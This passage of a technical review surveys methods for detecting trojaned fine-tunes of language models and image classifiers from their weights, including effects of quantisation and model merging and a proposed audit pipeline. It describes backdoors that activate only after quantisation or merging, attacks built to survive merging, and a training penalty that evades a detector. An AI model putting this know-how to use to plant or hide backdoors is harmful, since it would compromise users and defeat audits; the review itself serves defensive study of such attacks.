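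Bulut did not test an attacker who knows the method. The full study also covers only one model family, made-up tasks and poisoning rates of at least 4%. The clean fine-tunes used for comparison had the same training settings as the suspect ones. In a small trial on Gemma 3 1B, the method flagged all 9 trojaned full fine-tunes and none of the 27 clean ones. But when a smaller language model served as the reader, it flagged none of the 47 trojaned models.

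In Bulut's "full fine-tunes", the training software kept the embedding matrix frozen, and the script stops if that matrix has changed. The method would need changes to handle full fine-tunes that update their embeddings, like those in *What Broke & Why*.

### Learning what normal fine-tuning looks like

Bulut's method needs clean fine-tunes for comparison but no trojaned ones. Several other methods also use normal change as a baseline, so they don't need examples of every attack. They still need a definition of normal that suits the model being tested.

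The simplest approach is to measure how far a model's weights are from the base model's. *SilentCall* (2026) compares the distribution of values in each fine-tuned weight matrix with the distribution in the corresponding base matrix, without running the model. The largest gap between the two distributions was 1.25 to 1.95 times as large for poisoned models as for clean ones after the same number of training steps. But all these models used the same LoRA configuration, and a full fine-tune or a higher learning rate could move the weights further without any poisoning.

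*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses a finer comparison and tests it on full fine-tunes. It measures how strongly the weight change in the early layers acts on each token, then compares the result with about five clean fine-tunes of the same base model. This comparison is essential because the raw token rankings of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The method runs the base model once to get its internal representation of each token, but never runs the suspect model. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary trojaned models. An attacker who added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty reduced the detection rate to zero without weakening the trojan.

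The choice of early layers conflicts with Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' finding that early layers are the least useful for adapters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* attributes the disagreement to the type of training. That is plausible, but the methods also differ in that one searches for trigger words and the other for an unusually concentrated update.

Some methods need trojaned examples. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) places an update on a scale between harmful and harmless reference updates. According to Bulut, the method needed trojaned references to detect triggered behaviour, and with them it reached an AUC of 0.72.

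In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the weight change ΔW to choose which directions to monitor in the model's activations. For each layer, they compute the singular value decomposition of ΔW for the attention output projection and the MLP's down projection, and keep the 20 strongest output directions of each. They then run the model on ordinary conversations and record the range of cosine similarities between its activations and each direction. They flag an input if any of its similarities falls outside the recorded range for that direction.

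| Training | Triggered completions flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, five trigger types | 100% for four types, 67% for the other | 0.20–0.42% |
| Full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 100%, 100% and 93% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |

These are the best published results for one procedure across adapters and full fine-tunes. It works on both because it sets new ranges for every model and doesn't require a trojaned update to have a particular spectrum. But it labels inputs rather than models, so it raises no alarm unless someone types the trigger. It can therefore protect a model in use but can't show beforehand that the model is clean. Zhong and Raghunathan note that shuffling a model's hidden dimensions would defeat the procedure, although the large apparent change from the base model would be suspicious.

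They attribute the 67% result to trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", that were common in the ordinary conversations. That explains the result only partly at best, since a new model with unusual trigger words reached just 70%. In their full fine-tunes, the method also raised alarms before the trojans worked. The trojans took hold after about 250 training steps, but for two of the three trigger types the method already flagged every triggered prompt after 100 steps.

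MIST, a detector for image classifiers, also runs the model, but only on clean images. Pasini, Kim and Tonella designed it for teams that keep updating their own model with data they can't fully check (*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, 2026). The "spectra" in the title are histograms of a layer's internal values, not singular values.

1. The team splits its trusted training data in half, trains a network on one half and fine-tunes it on the other. It does this 15 times with different splits.
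2. For each pair of networks and each image class, it measures how far the histogram of values in the last convolutional layer moved during fine-tuning.
3. It computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of these distances. A new update with distances x gets the score D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), which is large if the histograms moved by an unusual amount or in an unusual combination.
4. It flags the update if D² exceeds a threshold that a clean update should pass only once in a thousand times, assuming the distances follow a normal distribution.

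Across four datasets and eight attacks, average accuracy was 95%, ranging from 86% on faces to 100% on traffic signs. Average accuracy fell to 89% when the model had first gone through an additional clean update, because the clean reference was further out of date. All the networks used the ResNet18 architecture, and Pasini and colleagues did not test adapters or language models. MIST also requires the original training data.

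## Rounded and quantised checkpoints

Subtracting a base model's weights from a fine-tune's gives the exact update only if both files store their weights precisely, and many of the files people download do not. *SilentCall* notes that released models quickly reappear as GGUF and AWQ files, which many people use to run models on their own computers. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary hardware, and AWQ is a method of storing weights at low precision, usually 4 bits.

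### How the formats round a weight

The bfloat16 format uses 16 bits per weight, seven of which store the binary digits after the leading 1. Between 1/64 and 1/32, its values are 1/8,192 apart, or about 0.00012. The gap doubles each time the weight doubles, so rounding changes a weight by at most about 0.4%.

Integer formats work differently. A group of weights shares one scale, and the file stores each weight as the number of its nearest level. With b bits there are 2^b levels, and if they are evenly spaced from −m to m, the step between them is

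s = 2m/(2^b − 1).

For m = 0.06, the step is about 0.00047 at 8 bits and 0.008 at 4 bits. One unusually large weight increases m and so makes the rounding coarser for its whole group.

Suppose fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.0213 to 0.0214.

| Format | Step | 0.0213 becomes | 0.0214 becomes | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.00012 | 0.02124 | 0.02136 | 0.00012 |
| 8-bit | 0.00047 | 0.02141 | 0.02141 | 0 |
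| 4-bit | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 |

A detector must first expand the stored level numbers into ordinary numbers. This restores the scale of the weights but not the digits lost in rounding. At 4 bits, each group has at most 16 different values, so a histogram of its weights becomes a row of spikes.

Practical methods improve on this scheme. NF4, the 4-bit format that QLoRA uses, spaces its levels unevenly. *AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) explains that AWQ sets its scales using sample data and then rounds each weight independently. GPTQ rounds weights one at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for each error, so a weight's stored value also depends on its neighbours.

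### Quantising a model or only its base

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, distinguish two ways of combining an adapter with quantisation:

Q(W) + ΔW and Q(W + ΔW).

With QLoRA, or any ordinary adapter loaded on top of a 4-bit base, the adapter stays separate and the detector can read it exactly as before. If someone instead adds the adapter to the base and then rounds the sum, the file no longer contains the adapter's factors B and A, and the auditor has to look for the update among the rounding errors.

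### An illustrative calculation

How much of an update survives depends on its size relative to the rounding error. In a hypothetical model, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has weights of typical size 0.02 in the range ±0.06. A rank-16 update to this matrix has entries of typical size 0.0001 and is spread equally over its 16 directions. The update's Frobenius norm is 0.0001 × 4,096, or 0.41, so each singular value is 0.41/√16, or about 0.10.

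If the rounding errors are independent and uniformly distributed over one step of size s, their standard deviation is s/√12. The largest singular value of an n × n matrix of such errors is about 2√n times that, or 128 times for n = 4096.

| Format of the fine-tuned file | Compared with | Standard deviation of the noise | Largest singular value of the noise | Singular values of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
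| bfloat16 | Exact base | 0.000035 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 8-bit | Exact base | 0.00014 | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| 4-bit | Exact base | 0.0023 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 4-bit | Base quantised in the same way | 0.00089 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The update stands out clearly in bfloat16 and at 8 bits. At 4 bits it disappears among noise three times as strong.

Quantising the base too helps (last row), because most weights then round to the same level in both files and their rounding errors cancel. A change of 0.0001 moves about one weight in 80 (0.0001/0.008) to another level, and the change then appears as a full step of 0.008. The typical difference is therefore √(0.008²/80), or 0.00089, which gives a largest singular value of 0.11.

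An update of strength 0.10 should be detectable even though the noise's largest singular value is 0.11, because the update and the noise add together. By a standard result for random matrices, a direction emerges once its strength exceeds half the noise's largest singular value. That threshold is less than 0.06 here, so the 16 directions should appear at about 0.13, just above the noise. Against the exact base, the update would need a strength of 0.15, so it stays hidden.

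This gain depends on rounding both files with the same method and the same steps. For AWQ and GPTQ, the auditor would also need the same sample data. With GPTQ, even a small update can change how neighbouring weights round, so fewer errors would cancel.

The assumed 4-bit error, about 11.5% of the typical weight, is realistic but a little high. Liu and Yan report a relative quantisation error of 9.4% for a real model. With their figure, the noise would fall from 0.30 to about 0.24, which is still enough to hide the update.

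The shape of the update matters more. If the whole update lay in one direction, its singular value would be 0.41, and it would stand out even at 4 bits. Size matters too. The example's update is 0.5% of the size of the weights, whereas the clean full fine-tunes in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* changed the weights by 0.06–0.11%. That study trained its models in 32-bit precision. If the base weights are bfloat16 values, as they often are, saving the fine-tune in the same format erases any change smaller than half the gap between adjacent values. Changes of 0.1% would often be too small to survive, except in weights close to zero, where the gaps are narrower.

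Even when the update stands out from the rounding noise, rounding can distort the results of a detector that summarises the whole spectrum. The unrounded update has an energy concentration of 0.0625, but rounding adds about 4,000 small singular values, which by the same calculation lower the concentration to about 0.011 in bfloat16 and 0.003 at 8 bits. Keeping only the singular values above the noise would largely correct this.

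### Why the trojan can survive when the signal doesn't

Rounding noise can hide an update from a detector without stopping the update from working. In the 4-bit example, the noise reaches a strength of 0.30 only along its strongest directions. Along a pair of input and output directions chosen in advance, its strength is typically 0.0023, about a fortieth of the update's, so a trigger that activates the update's input direction can still work. A detector that isn't given this direction has to search all of them, and there are always some in which the noise is stronger than the update.

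Methods that test particular directions might therefore be less affected by quantisation than methods that look for the largest singular values. Bulut's weight reader, for example, measures how the last MLP's response to a given token has changed. Bulut's results don't cover quantised files, so this is a conjecture.

### Tests on quantised models

No published study appears to have tested a detector that classifies models from their weights alone on checkpoints quantised in GGUF, GPTQ, AWQ or any other format. The closest measurement is in *Quantization Blindspots*, where Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five defences on two trojaned image classifiers. All five defences need to run the model. Four missed both trojans even at full precision. The fifth, Neural Cleanse, is a form of trigger inversion. It searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every image to a given class, and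 flags a class whose patch is unusually small.

| Classifier | Precision | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 32-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | Detected |
| Objects | 8-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | Missed |
| Objects | 4-bit, simulated | 52.7% | 91.0% | Missed |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 32-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | Detected |
| Traffic signs | 8-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | Missed |
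| Traffic signs | 4-bit, simulated | 95.6% | 99.3% | Detected |

Rounding to 8 bits left the classifiers' behaviour unchanged, yet it harmed detection more than rounding to 4 bits did. On the full-precision object classifier, the target class had a patch size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. On the 8-bit models, every class had the same patch size, 27.9. Pandey and Ye attribute this to flat regions and jumps that rounding creates in the function being optimised. But identical values for every class suggest a more basic problem: the search received no useful gradients from the 8-bit software. The simulated 4-bit models avoided this problem because their rounded weights were expanded into ordinary numbers before use.

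If so, the 8-bit failures are weak evidence about whether rounding removes the traces of a trojan, and no evidence about weight-based detectors, which don't need gradients from the suspect model. The sample is also tiny, and the results don't cover false alarms on clean quantised models. The experiment does show that ordinary trojans can keep working after rounding.

Trojans don't always survive quantisation. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), AI agents planted trojans in models that process images and text by editing the weights directly. One trojan still worked on 96% of triggered inputs at 4 bits but stopped working at 8 bits. Some other edited models became useless after quantisation, although the unedited versions still worked. An auditor therefore can't rely on quantisation to remove a trojan, or assume that a trojan that survives at one precision survives at all of them.

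The TrojAI final report warns that pruning, which sets some weights to zero, and quantisation can change weight distributions in ways that "mimic or obscure backdoor patterns". The report gives no measurements of this, but both effects are plausible. Noise can hide an update, as in the 4-bit example. Rounding or pruning can also set many weights to the same value, resembling the block of identical weights that Fields and colleagues found in networks trained to evade their test. A detector that has learned to treat such a block as suspicious could flag a harmless compressed model.

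### Behaviour that appears only after quantisation

Quantisation can also activate harmful behaviour. Many different full-precision weights round to the same stored value, so two models that behave differently at full precision can become identical once quantised. An attacker can therefore publish a model that passes tests at full precision but misbehaves once the user quantises it. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) demonstrated such attacks on classifiers, and *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) did so on language models. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extended the attacks to GGUF.

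Liu and Yan studied the problem in models that call software tools. At full precision, their altered models never made the attacker's tool call on held-out prompts containing the trigger. After quantisation, the attack's success rate was 76% to 100% across models and tasks, taking the most successful of three formats for each. In a separate test, two servers loaded the same file, one at 16 bits and the other at 4 bits. The 4-bit server made the unwanted call in all ten runs of every test prompt, including prompts without the trigger, and the 16-bit server never made it.

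Simple weight statistics did not reveal these models. The largest singular value's share was 0.105 in both the clean base and an altered full-precision model, and kurtosis was 3.50 in one and 3.49 in the other. These figures describe whole weight matrices, and the base dominates them because the alteration was about 3% of the weights' size. An auditor who subtracts the base would see the change, though Liu and Yan say it would look like a harmless LoRA fine-tune. They did not report testing this with a trained trojan classifier.

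An adapter can be made to misbehave only when its base model is quantised, even if the base model itself is trustworthy. Li and colleagues altered three published adapters so that, only on a quantised base, they made wrong decisions about one category of input, with no trigger phrase. The moderation adapter, for instance, labelled requests about a prohibited subject as safe.

| Task | Wrong decisions at full precision | With five 4-bit methods | With a 4-bit GGUF base |
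|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | 7.3% | 48–94% | Not reported |
| Financial sentiment | 1.3% | 94–100% | 44% |
| Choosing a software function | 0% | 88–98% | 55% |

The original adapters made the same wrong decisions at most 10% of the time in any of these settings. The altered adapters' weights looked almost the same as the originals', partly because each altered adapter started from the original. For the moderation adapter, the Frobenius norm was 14.82 before the change and 14.85 after, and the stable rank was 1.27 in both. This comparison doesn't show what a trained classifier such as PEFTGuard would find. But a detector that reads only the adapter gets the same input whatever base the user loads, so it might flag such an adapter but can't determine at which precision the adapter misbehaves.

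The file to audit is the one that will run, or the exact combination of files if an adapter stays separate from its base. Checking another 4-bit version isn't enough, because one of Liu and Yan's attacks worked on 87% of triggered inputs after AWQ quantisation and on none after GPTQ. Li and colleagues found that merging the adapter into the base before quantising lowered the average rate of wrong decisions in all three tasks, but only to between 43% and 63%.

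Pandey and Ye recommend running defences before quantisation, because the defences may work better then. This is sensible for finding ordinary trojans, and the rounding calculation supports it for weight-based detectors. However, a clean result before quantisation does not rule out a trojan in the quantised version, which needs its own test. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) reports that testing the exact quantised model would have exposed the harmful behaviour in every experiment in that study.

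Li and colleagues ran such a test on each adapter, using the same labelled examples at full precision and on the quantised base. They rejected an adapter if quantisation introduced too many new errors in any category. The test caught the altered adapters in 99–100% of trials and rejected the originals in at most 4%. It worked without knowledge of the attack because the affected inputs were ordinary examples of the task. If the behaviour also required a secret phrase, the test would miss it unless one of the examples contained that phrase.

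## Merged models

An update can disappear among the other updates in a merged model, just as it can disappear among rounding errors in a quantised file, but the other updates resemble it far more than rounding errors do. Merging is popular because it combines the skills of several fine-tunes without further training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, count more than 160 merged derivatives of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on Hugging Face.

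### How merging works

A merged model's weights are those of the shared base plus a weighted sum of updates, λ₁ΔW₁ + … + λₙΔWₙ. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual ways to set the coefficients. Simple averaging suits models trained for the same task. Task arithmetic uses one fixed value, typically 0.3, however many models there are. AdaMerging chooses a separate coefficient for each layer.

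Two common variants edit the updates before adding them. TIES sets the smallest entries of each update to zero, chooses a sign for each weight and leaves out the entries with the opposite sign. DARE drops entries at random and scales up the rest to compensate.

Merging methods such as DARE change a detector's features even when every model is clean. If DARE drops 90% of an update's entries and multiplies the rest by ten, the Frobenius norm rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and the kurtosis of the entries rises tenfold. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect high kurtosis in trojaned updates, so their detector might flag a clean model merged with DARE.

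### Adapters and full models

A model with a single merged adapter is the easiest case for an auditor, who can recover the update by subtracting the base weights. But the subtraction gives (α/r)BA, and the published adapter detectors were trained on BA. If α is twice the rank r, every entry is twice as large as it would be in their training data. With DoRA, the difference also includes the effect of rescaling the columns.

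Combining several adapters can produce different updates from the same files. Placing the factors side by side gives the exact sum:

[B₁ B₂][A₁; A₂] = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂.

The rank of the result can be as high as the two ranks added together. Adding the factors entry by entry keeps the original rank but creates extra terms:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁.

The last two terms connect one adapter's input directions to the other's output directions, and neither adapter contained them.

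When several full models are averaged, their updates overlap in every matrix. How large the result is depends on how similar the updates are. Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of only 0.042 between updates for different image tasks, while Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, found about 0.55 between updates for the same task. If n updates each have norm s and an average similarity of c, the merged update has norm

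λs √(n(1 + (n − 1)c)).

The merged update has size 0.81s for six different tasks at λ = 0.3, and 0.77s for ten models of one task at λ = 0.1. Both merged updates are nearly as large as an ordinary one, although they contain the trojaned update at only 30% and 10% of its strength, respectively.

Merging models of the same task weakens the trojan's signal particularly strongly. A trojaned fine-tune can be written as a clean fine-tune plus a difference V, which Pawlak and colleagues call a backdoor vector. Averaging the trojaned model with nine clean ones reduces V to V/10, while the changes that all ten models share keep their full size.

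### A worked example

Suppose an auditor's detector learned from unmerged adapters like the clean and trojaned ones in the table, and someone then averages two updates with weights of one half. If the input directions of one update are perpendicular to those of the other, and the same is true of their output directions, the merged update has the singular values of both, each halved.

| Update | Singular values | Largest | Concentration | Norm |
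|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 6.0 |
| Trojaned | 6, 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 0.50 | 6.9 |
| Strong clean | 8, 4, 4, 4 | 8 | 0.40 | 10.6 |
| Trojaned + clean | 3, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 4.6 |
| Clean + clean | 1.5 (eight times) | 1.5 | 0.13 | 4.2 |
| Trojaned + strong clean | 4, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 6.3 |
| Clean + strong clean | 4, 2, 2, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 6.1 |

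Merging the trojaned update with the ordinary clean one reduces the singular value of the trojan's main direction from 6 to 3. The merged update has the same largest singular value and concentration as an unmerged clean adapter, and a lower norm. Merging also raises the trojaned update's spectral entropy from 1.24 to 2.01, past the clean update's 1.39.

The trojan would still stand out against a merge of two clean updates, which has half the concentration. But this comparison fails when the partner is the strong clean update, because the largest direction is then benign. The clean and trojaned merges have the same largest singular value and the same concentration, and their norms differ only slightly.

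The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how merging would change Lelle's statistic, the spread of update sizes across an adapter's matrices. Averaging two perpendicular updates of equal size multiplies that size by 0.71, so merging with a clean adapter of matching sizes would lower even Lelle's highest-scoring poisoned adapter from 1.119 to about 0.79. That is well below the score of every unmerged clean adapter, so a threshold set on unmerged adapters would miss every merged trojan. The estimate is rough because real updates are not exactly perpendicular, and a low overall similarity doesn't guarantee that their main directions are perpendicular.

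### Recovering the parts

An auditor can't in general work backwards from the sum to the updates. For any matrix X,

λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂ = λ₁(ΔW₁ + X) + λ₂(ΔW₂ − (λ₁/λ₂)X).

A merged model's weight change doesn't uniquely determine its parents' changes. For example, a merged change of 5 could be the average of 4 and 6, or of 10 and 0. This ambiguity remains even if both parents are known to be low-rank adapters, because an invertible matrix G can mix the columns of [B₁ B₂] across the two adapters without changing the product, provided G⁻¹ is applied to the stacked A₁ and A₂.

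The base model is easier to identify if the auditor has a list of candidates. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so subtracting the right base leaves a much smaller difference than subtracting an unrelated model. Any matrix that none of the parents changed will match the base exactly. A closely related model, such as the chat version of the base, is harder to rule out, and subtracting it by mistake adds the difference between the two versions to the apparent update.

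The coefficients can be estimated if the auditor also has the parents' files. For a plain weighted sum, this means choosing the λs that minimise

‖(W′ − W₀) − λ₁ΔW₁ − … − λₙΔWₙ‖².

A merge has only a few unknown coefficients and millions of weights, so the coefficients are usually well determined. A remainder no larger than rounding error suggests that the list of parents is complete. If one parent is missing and its update is nearly perpendicular to the others, the remainder is approximately that update multiplied by an unknown coefficient. The remainder's concentration and entropy don't depend on this coefficient, so a detector could still use them. If the parents were trained on the same task, the fit would attribute part of the missing update to the known parents and distort their estimated coefficients. TIES and DARE merges also aren't simple sums of the parents' updates, though an auditor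 could rerun TIES on the suspected parents and compare the result with the file.

Zhang and colleagues suggest another way to identify a merged model's parent: the parent's owner could plant a harmless trojan in it as a watermark, then check whether the merged model reacts to the trigger. This works only if the owner planted the watermark before the merge.

### Do trojans survive merging?

A weaker signal in the weights matters only if the trojan still works. Zhang and colleagues tried five methods of merging six fine-tunes of CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text. One of the six contained a trojan for CIFAR100, a 100-class image task.

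| Trojan | Attack success before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a fixed patch | 100% | 1–5% |
| Dynamic Backdoor, an optimised patch | 100% | 5–28% |
| BadMerging, designed to survive merging | 100% | 97–99% |

Merging mostly removed ordinary trojans along with their signal, but the BadMerging attack survived. Under task arithmetic, it worked on 98% of triggered images with the trojaned update scaled to 30% of its strength. It still worked on 93% when the merge contained eight models.

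Some of this resilience comes from the base model rather than the trojaned update. BadMerging uses a trigger chosen to fool the base model, and that trigger alone worked on about 96% of images in a merge of the five benign updates. When the merge also included a fine-tune for the attacked task that had not been trained on the trigger, it worked on between 11% and 52%. A detector that examines only ΔW can't find this weakness because it was already in W₀.

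Pawlak and colleagues ran a harsher test, averaging one trojaned model with nine clean ones for the same task. BadNets worked on 0.2–0.3% of triggered images. BadMerging worked on 27% of them for CIFAR100 and 84% for another dataset, whereas Zhang and colleagues report over 90% in all their same-task tests. Pawlak and colleagues' own attack reached 97% for CIFAR100 and almost 100% for the other dataset.

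In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) merged language-model adapters carrying a trojan with clean ones for commonsense reasoning, medical questions and programming. The trojans made the model answer harmful requests, insult the user or refuse to help. The table gives average success rates for the commonsense adapters.

| Merge type | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan adapter covers the same matrices as the clean one | 55% | 69% |
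| Trojan adapter covers all attention and feed-forward matrices | 90% | 68% |
| Trojan adapter covers only feed-forward matrices | 96% | 83% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama prompts contained one of three triggers and the Mistral prompts contained all three. Two other merge types reached 74% and 96% on Llama, and 60% and 73% on Mistral. Most of the programming and medical results were above 90%, and the averages on Qwen2.5-14B were around 97%.

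Most of these merges added both adapters at full strength, so they didn't dilute the trojan as averaging does. When Liu and colleagues halved both weights on Llama, the trojan's success rate fell from 91% to 67% for the feed-forward merge and from 45% to 34% when the adapters covered the same matrices.

The adapter detectors can miss a trojan added by the feed-forward merge. If the clean adapter changes only the query and value matrices and keeps its full weight, the merge leaves those matrices unchanged. PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT use only those matrices, so they must classify the merged adapter the same way as the clean one. The spectral detector also ignores feed-forward matrices. This gap is serious because Liu and colleagues found that 558 of the 796 LoRA adapters shared for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed all the attention and feed-forward matrices. The trojan may also be concentrated in the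 feed-forward matrices. In Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, removing the feed-forward part of a trojaned Llama-2-7B adapter cut the share of answers containing an injected brand name from 92.5% to 35%.

### Evidence that merging weakens trojans

Some researchers use merging as a defence. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora and colleagues, 2024) found that it can remove trojans from language models. *BadJudge* (2025) merges two poisoned models that grade other models' answers, giving them equal weight, and attributes the protection to dilution. Sun and colleagues used "fine-mixing", which mixes the suspect weights with clean ones and then fine-tunes on clean data. It cut a trojan's success rate from 100% to 7.2%, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed at 96%, but the fine-tuning may account for part of the drop.

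Merging a trojaned adapter with a clean one does not reliably remove the trojan. Liu and colleagues merged their trojaned adapters with one trained for safety, at weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The trojans' success rate fell only from 99.6% to 90.6% in the medical adapters and to 98.5% in the programming ones.

Chen and colleagues found that trojans in newer models can survive merging or be mostly removed by it. They adapted *Merge Hijacking* (2025), an attack that spreads a trojan to merged language models through one malicious upload, to make models answer harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trojan worked on 48% of triggered requests before merging and on 22–47% after merging with one clean model, depending on the merging method. Merging with two clean models by task arithmetic reduced this to 5%. In Gemma-2-9B, merging sometimes made the trojan slightly stronger.

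The SMOKE attack reverses the usual pattern, because its backdoor works only after merging. The uploaded model refused every harmful request in the test, with or without the trigger. After it was merged with one or two clean models, the merged model answered 86–96% of triggered harmful requests across Llama, Gemma and Qwen, whether the merge used task arithmetic, TIES or DARE. Testing the parent models' behaviour therefore can't establish that the merged model is safe.

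### Detectors on merged models

There appears to be no published test of a weight-based detector on merged models. The merging studies tested detectors that run the model, and their results differ. On BadMerging, Neural Cleanse missed the trojan both before and after merging, with an average anomaly score of 1.2 against a threshold of 2. On SMOKE, BEAT separated triggered from clean requests with an AUC of 0.50 to 0.57 on the uploaded models and 0.94 to 1.00 on the merged ones. BEAT classifies requests, so these figures depend on having triggered requests to test and don't indicate whether SMOKE leaves a trace in the uploaded model's weights.

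Results on unmerged models are only indirect evidence about merged ones. PEFTGuard worked across adapter ranks, which suggests that the higher rank of a combined adapter need not be a problem in itself, but each adapter in those tests contained only one update. The linear classifier of Huster and colleagues divides each update by its standard deviation, which would cancel a coefficient shared by all the parents but would not remove the other parents' updates.

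Pawlak and colleagues found that the backdoor vectors of BadMerging trojans had cosine similarities of 0.60 to 0.72 with one another, higher than those between clean updates for the same task. A detector might be able to search a merged update for this shared direction, but they did not try this. They also obtained each vector by subtracting a clean fine-tune from a trojaned one, which an auditor with only the merged file can't do.

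## What an auditing tool for every format would require

No single published detector accepts adapters, full fine-tunes, quantised checkpoints and merged models. Most of the parts needed to build one exist, and an auditor could combine them in eight steps, but nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Established | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the format | Configuration files and matrix shapes reveal an adapter's method and rank | Recognising a merged adapter inside a full-sized file |
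| 2. Expand quantised values | Each format defines the conversion exactly | Filtering out the rounding noise |
| 3. Identify and verify the base | A hash confirms a known file | Choosing an unnamed base from a list of candidates |
| 4. Compute the effective update | The algebra for each format | A detector that uses every changed module |
| 5. Remove dependence on factorisation, scale and size | Working from the product BA removes the dependence on factorisation | Removing scale and size without losing the signal |
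| 6. Compare with clean fine-tunes | This works when the training settings match | Choosing references when the settings are unknown |
| 7. Decline unfamiliar configurations | Detectors can fail there without warning | Any particular rule for declining |
| 8. Check behaviour | Running the model finds some trojans that weight readers miss | A rule for combining the two kinds of evidence |

### From the file to the weight change

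Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that attackers can put malware in a model file and have it run as soon as someone loads the file, so the auditor should scan for malware first. The auditor can then read an adapter's configuration file, which gives the rank, as Lelle notes, and normally the method, the constant α and the name of the base model. The uploader controls this file, but the auditor can use the stored matrices to confirm the rank and see whether the adapter uses DoRA or AdaLoRA. The matrices don't show α, but the loading software reads it from the same configuration file, so the stated value is the one that takes effect.

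A full-sized file is harder to classify. If the difference between each changed matrix and its base version has 16 clear singular values and only rounding noise below them, the file is probably a base model with one rank-16 adapter merged into it.

An auditor has to expand a quantised file into ordinary numbers. As the rounding calculation showed, the auditor should then subtract a base model quantised in the same way and ignore singular values that rounding noise alone could produce. No published study has tested either correction with a trojan detector.

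Anyone can verify a public base model by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, with the publisher's. Lelle relies on this check when assuming that an attacker can't alter the base. But a matching hash doesn't show that the base is clean, and subtracting a trojaned base hides its trojan. If the uploader doesn't name a base, the auditor can match up the hidden units with those of each plausible candidate, in case someone has shuffled them, then subtract each candidate and keep the one that leaves the smallest difference.

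The effective update then depends on the format.

| File | Effective update |
|---|---|
| LoRA, LoRA+ or QLoRA adapter | (α/r)BA |
| AdaLoRA adapter | PΛQ, times any scaling constant in its configuration |
| DoRA adapter | m(W₀ + (α/r)BA)/‖W₀ + (α/r)BA‖ − W₀ |
| Full fine-tune or merged model | W′ − W₀ |
| Quantised checkpoint | Expanded W′ minus the base quantised in the same way |

The tool needs this for every changed module, including the feed-forward matrices that PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT ignore. Embeddings, biases and normalisation layers can change too. If the detector can't use one of these, the tool should at least report the change.

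### From the weight change to a verdict

Multiplying out the factors removes the dependence on factorisation, and Lelle's division by √(dk) adjusts for each matrix's dimensions. Dividing the singular values by the Frobenius norm removes the scale, so that (6, 2, 2, 2) and (3, 1, 1, 1) both become (0.87, 0.29, 0.29, 0.29). But overall scale separated the clean and poisoned Llama adapters in Lelle's study, so it is safer to keep it as a separate feature. Normalisation also doesn't make formats equivalent. Z-PEFT relies mostly on the shape of the spectrum, and its ranking still partly reversed on AdaLoRA.

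The scores therefore need a baseline from the same configuration. Suppose an auditor trains n clean reference models and sets the threshold at the highest of their scores. Another clean model from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores, so the chance of a false alarm is

1/(n + 1).

If a detector flags any model that scores above all n clean references, its false alarm rate is 1/(n + 1). That is 20% with four references, the number of clean adapters in Lelle's calibration set, and 1% with 99. A trojaned model can also score unusually low, as PEFTGuard's results on AdaLoRA show. Flagging scores below the lowest reference as well would catch trojaned models that score below every clean one, but it would double the false alarm rate to 2/(n + 1).

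An auditor often cannot know whether the references match. An adapter file gives the rank and the changed modules, but usually not the learning rate, the number of training steps or the data. Bulut tested only references with matching settings. An auditor could train references over a range of plausible settings, but this would widen the range that counts as normal, and more trojans would fall within it.

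The tool should return no verdict on a model if its base, adapter method, rank, changed modules or precision lies outside the calibration set. The AdaLoRA reversals show that detectors don't do this by themselves. A simple rule is to list the tested configurations and exclude all others. A more flexible rule would also exclude updates whose features are far from those of every reference, though a trojan might cause that distance. Since attackers can choose an unusual format on purpose, a model that gets no verdict should be treated as not cleared and sent for other checks.

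### Checking behaviour

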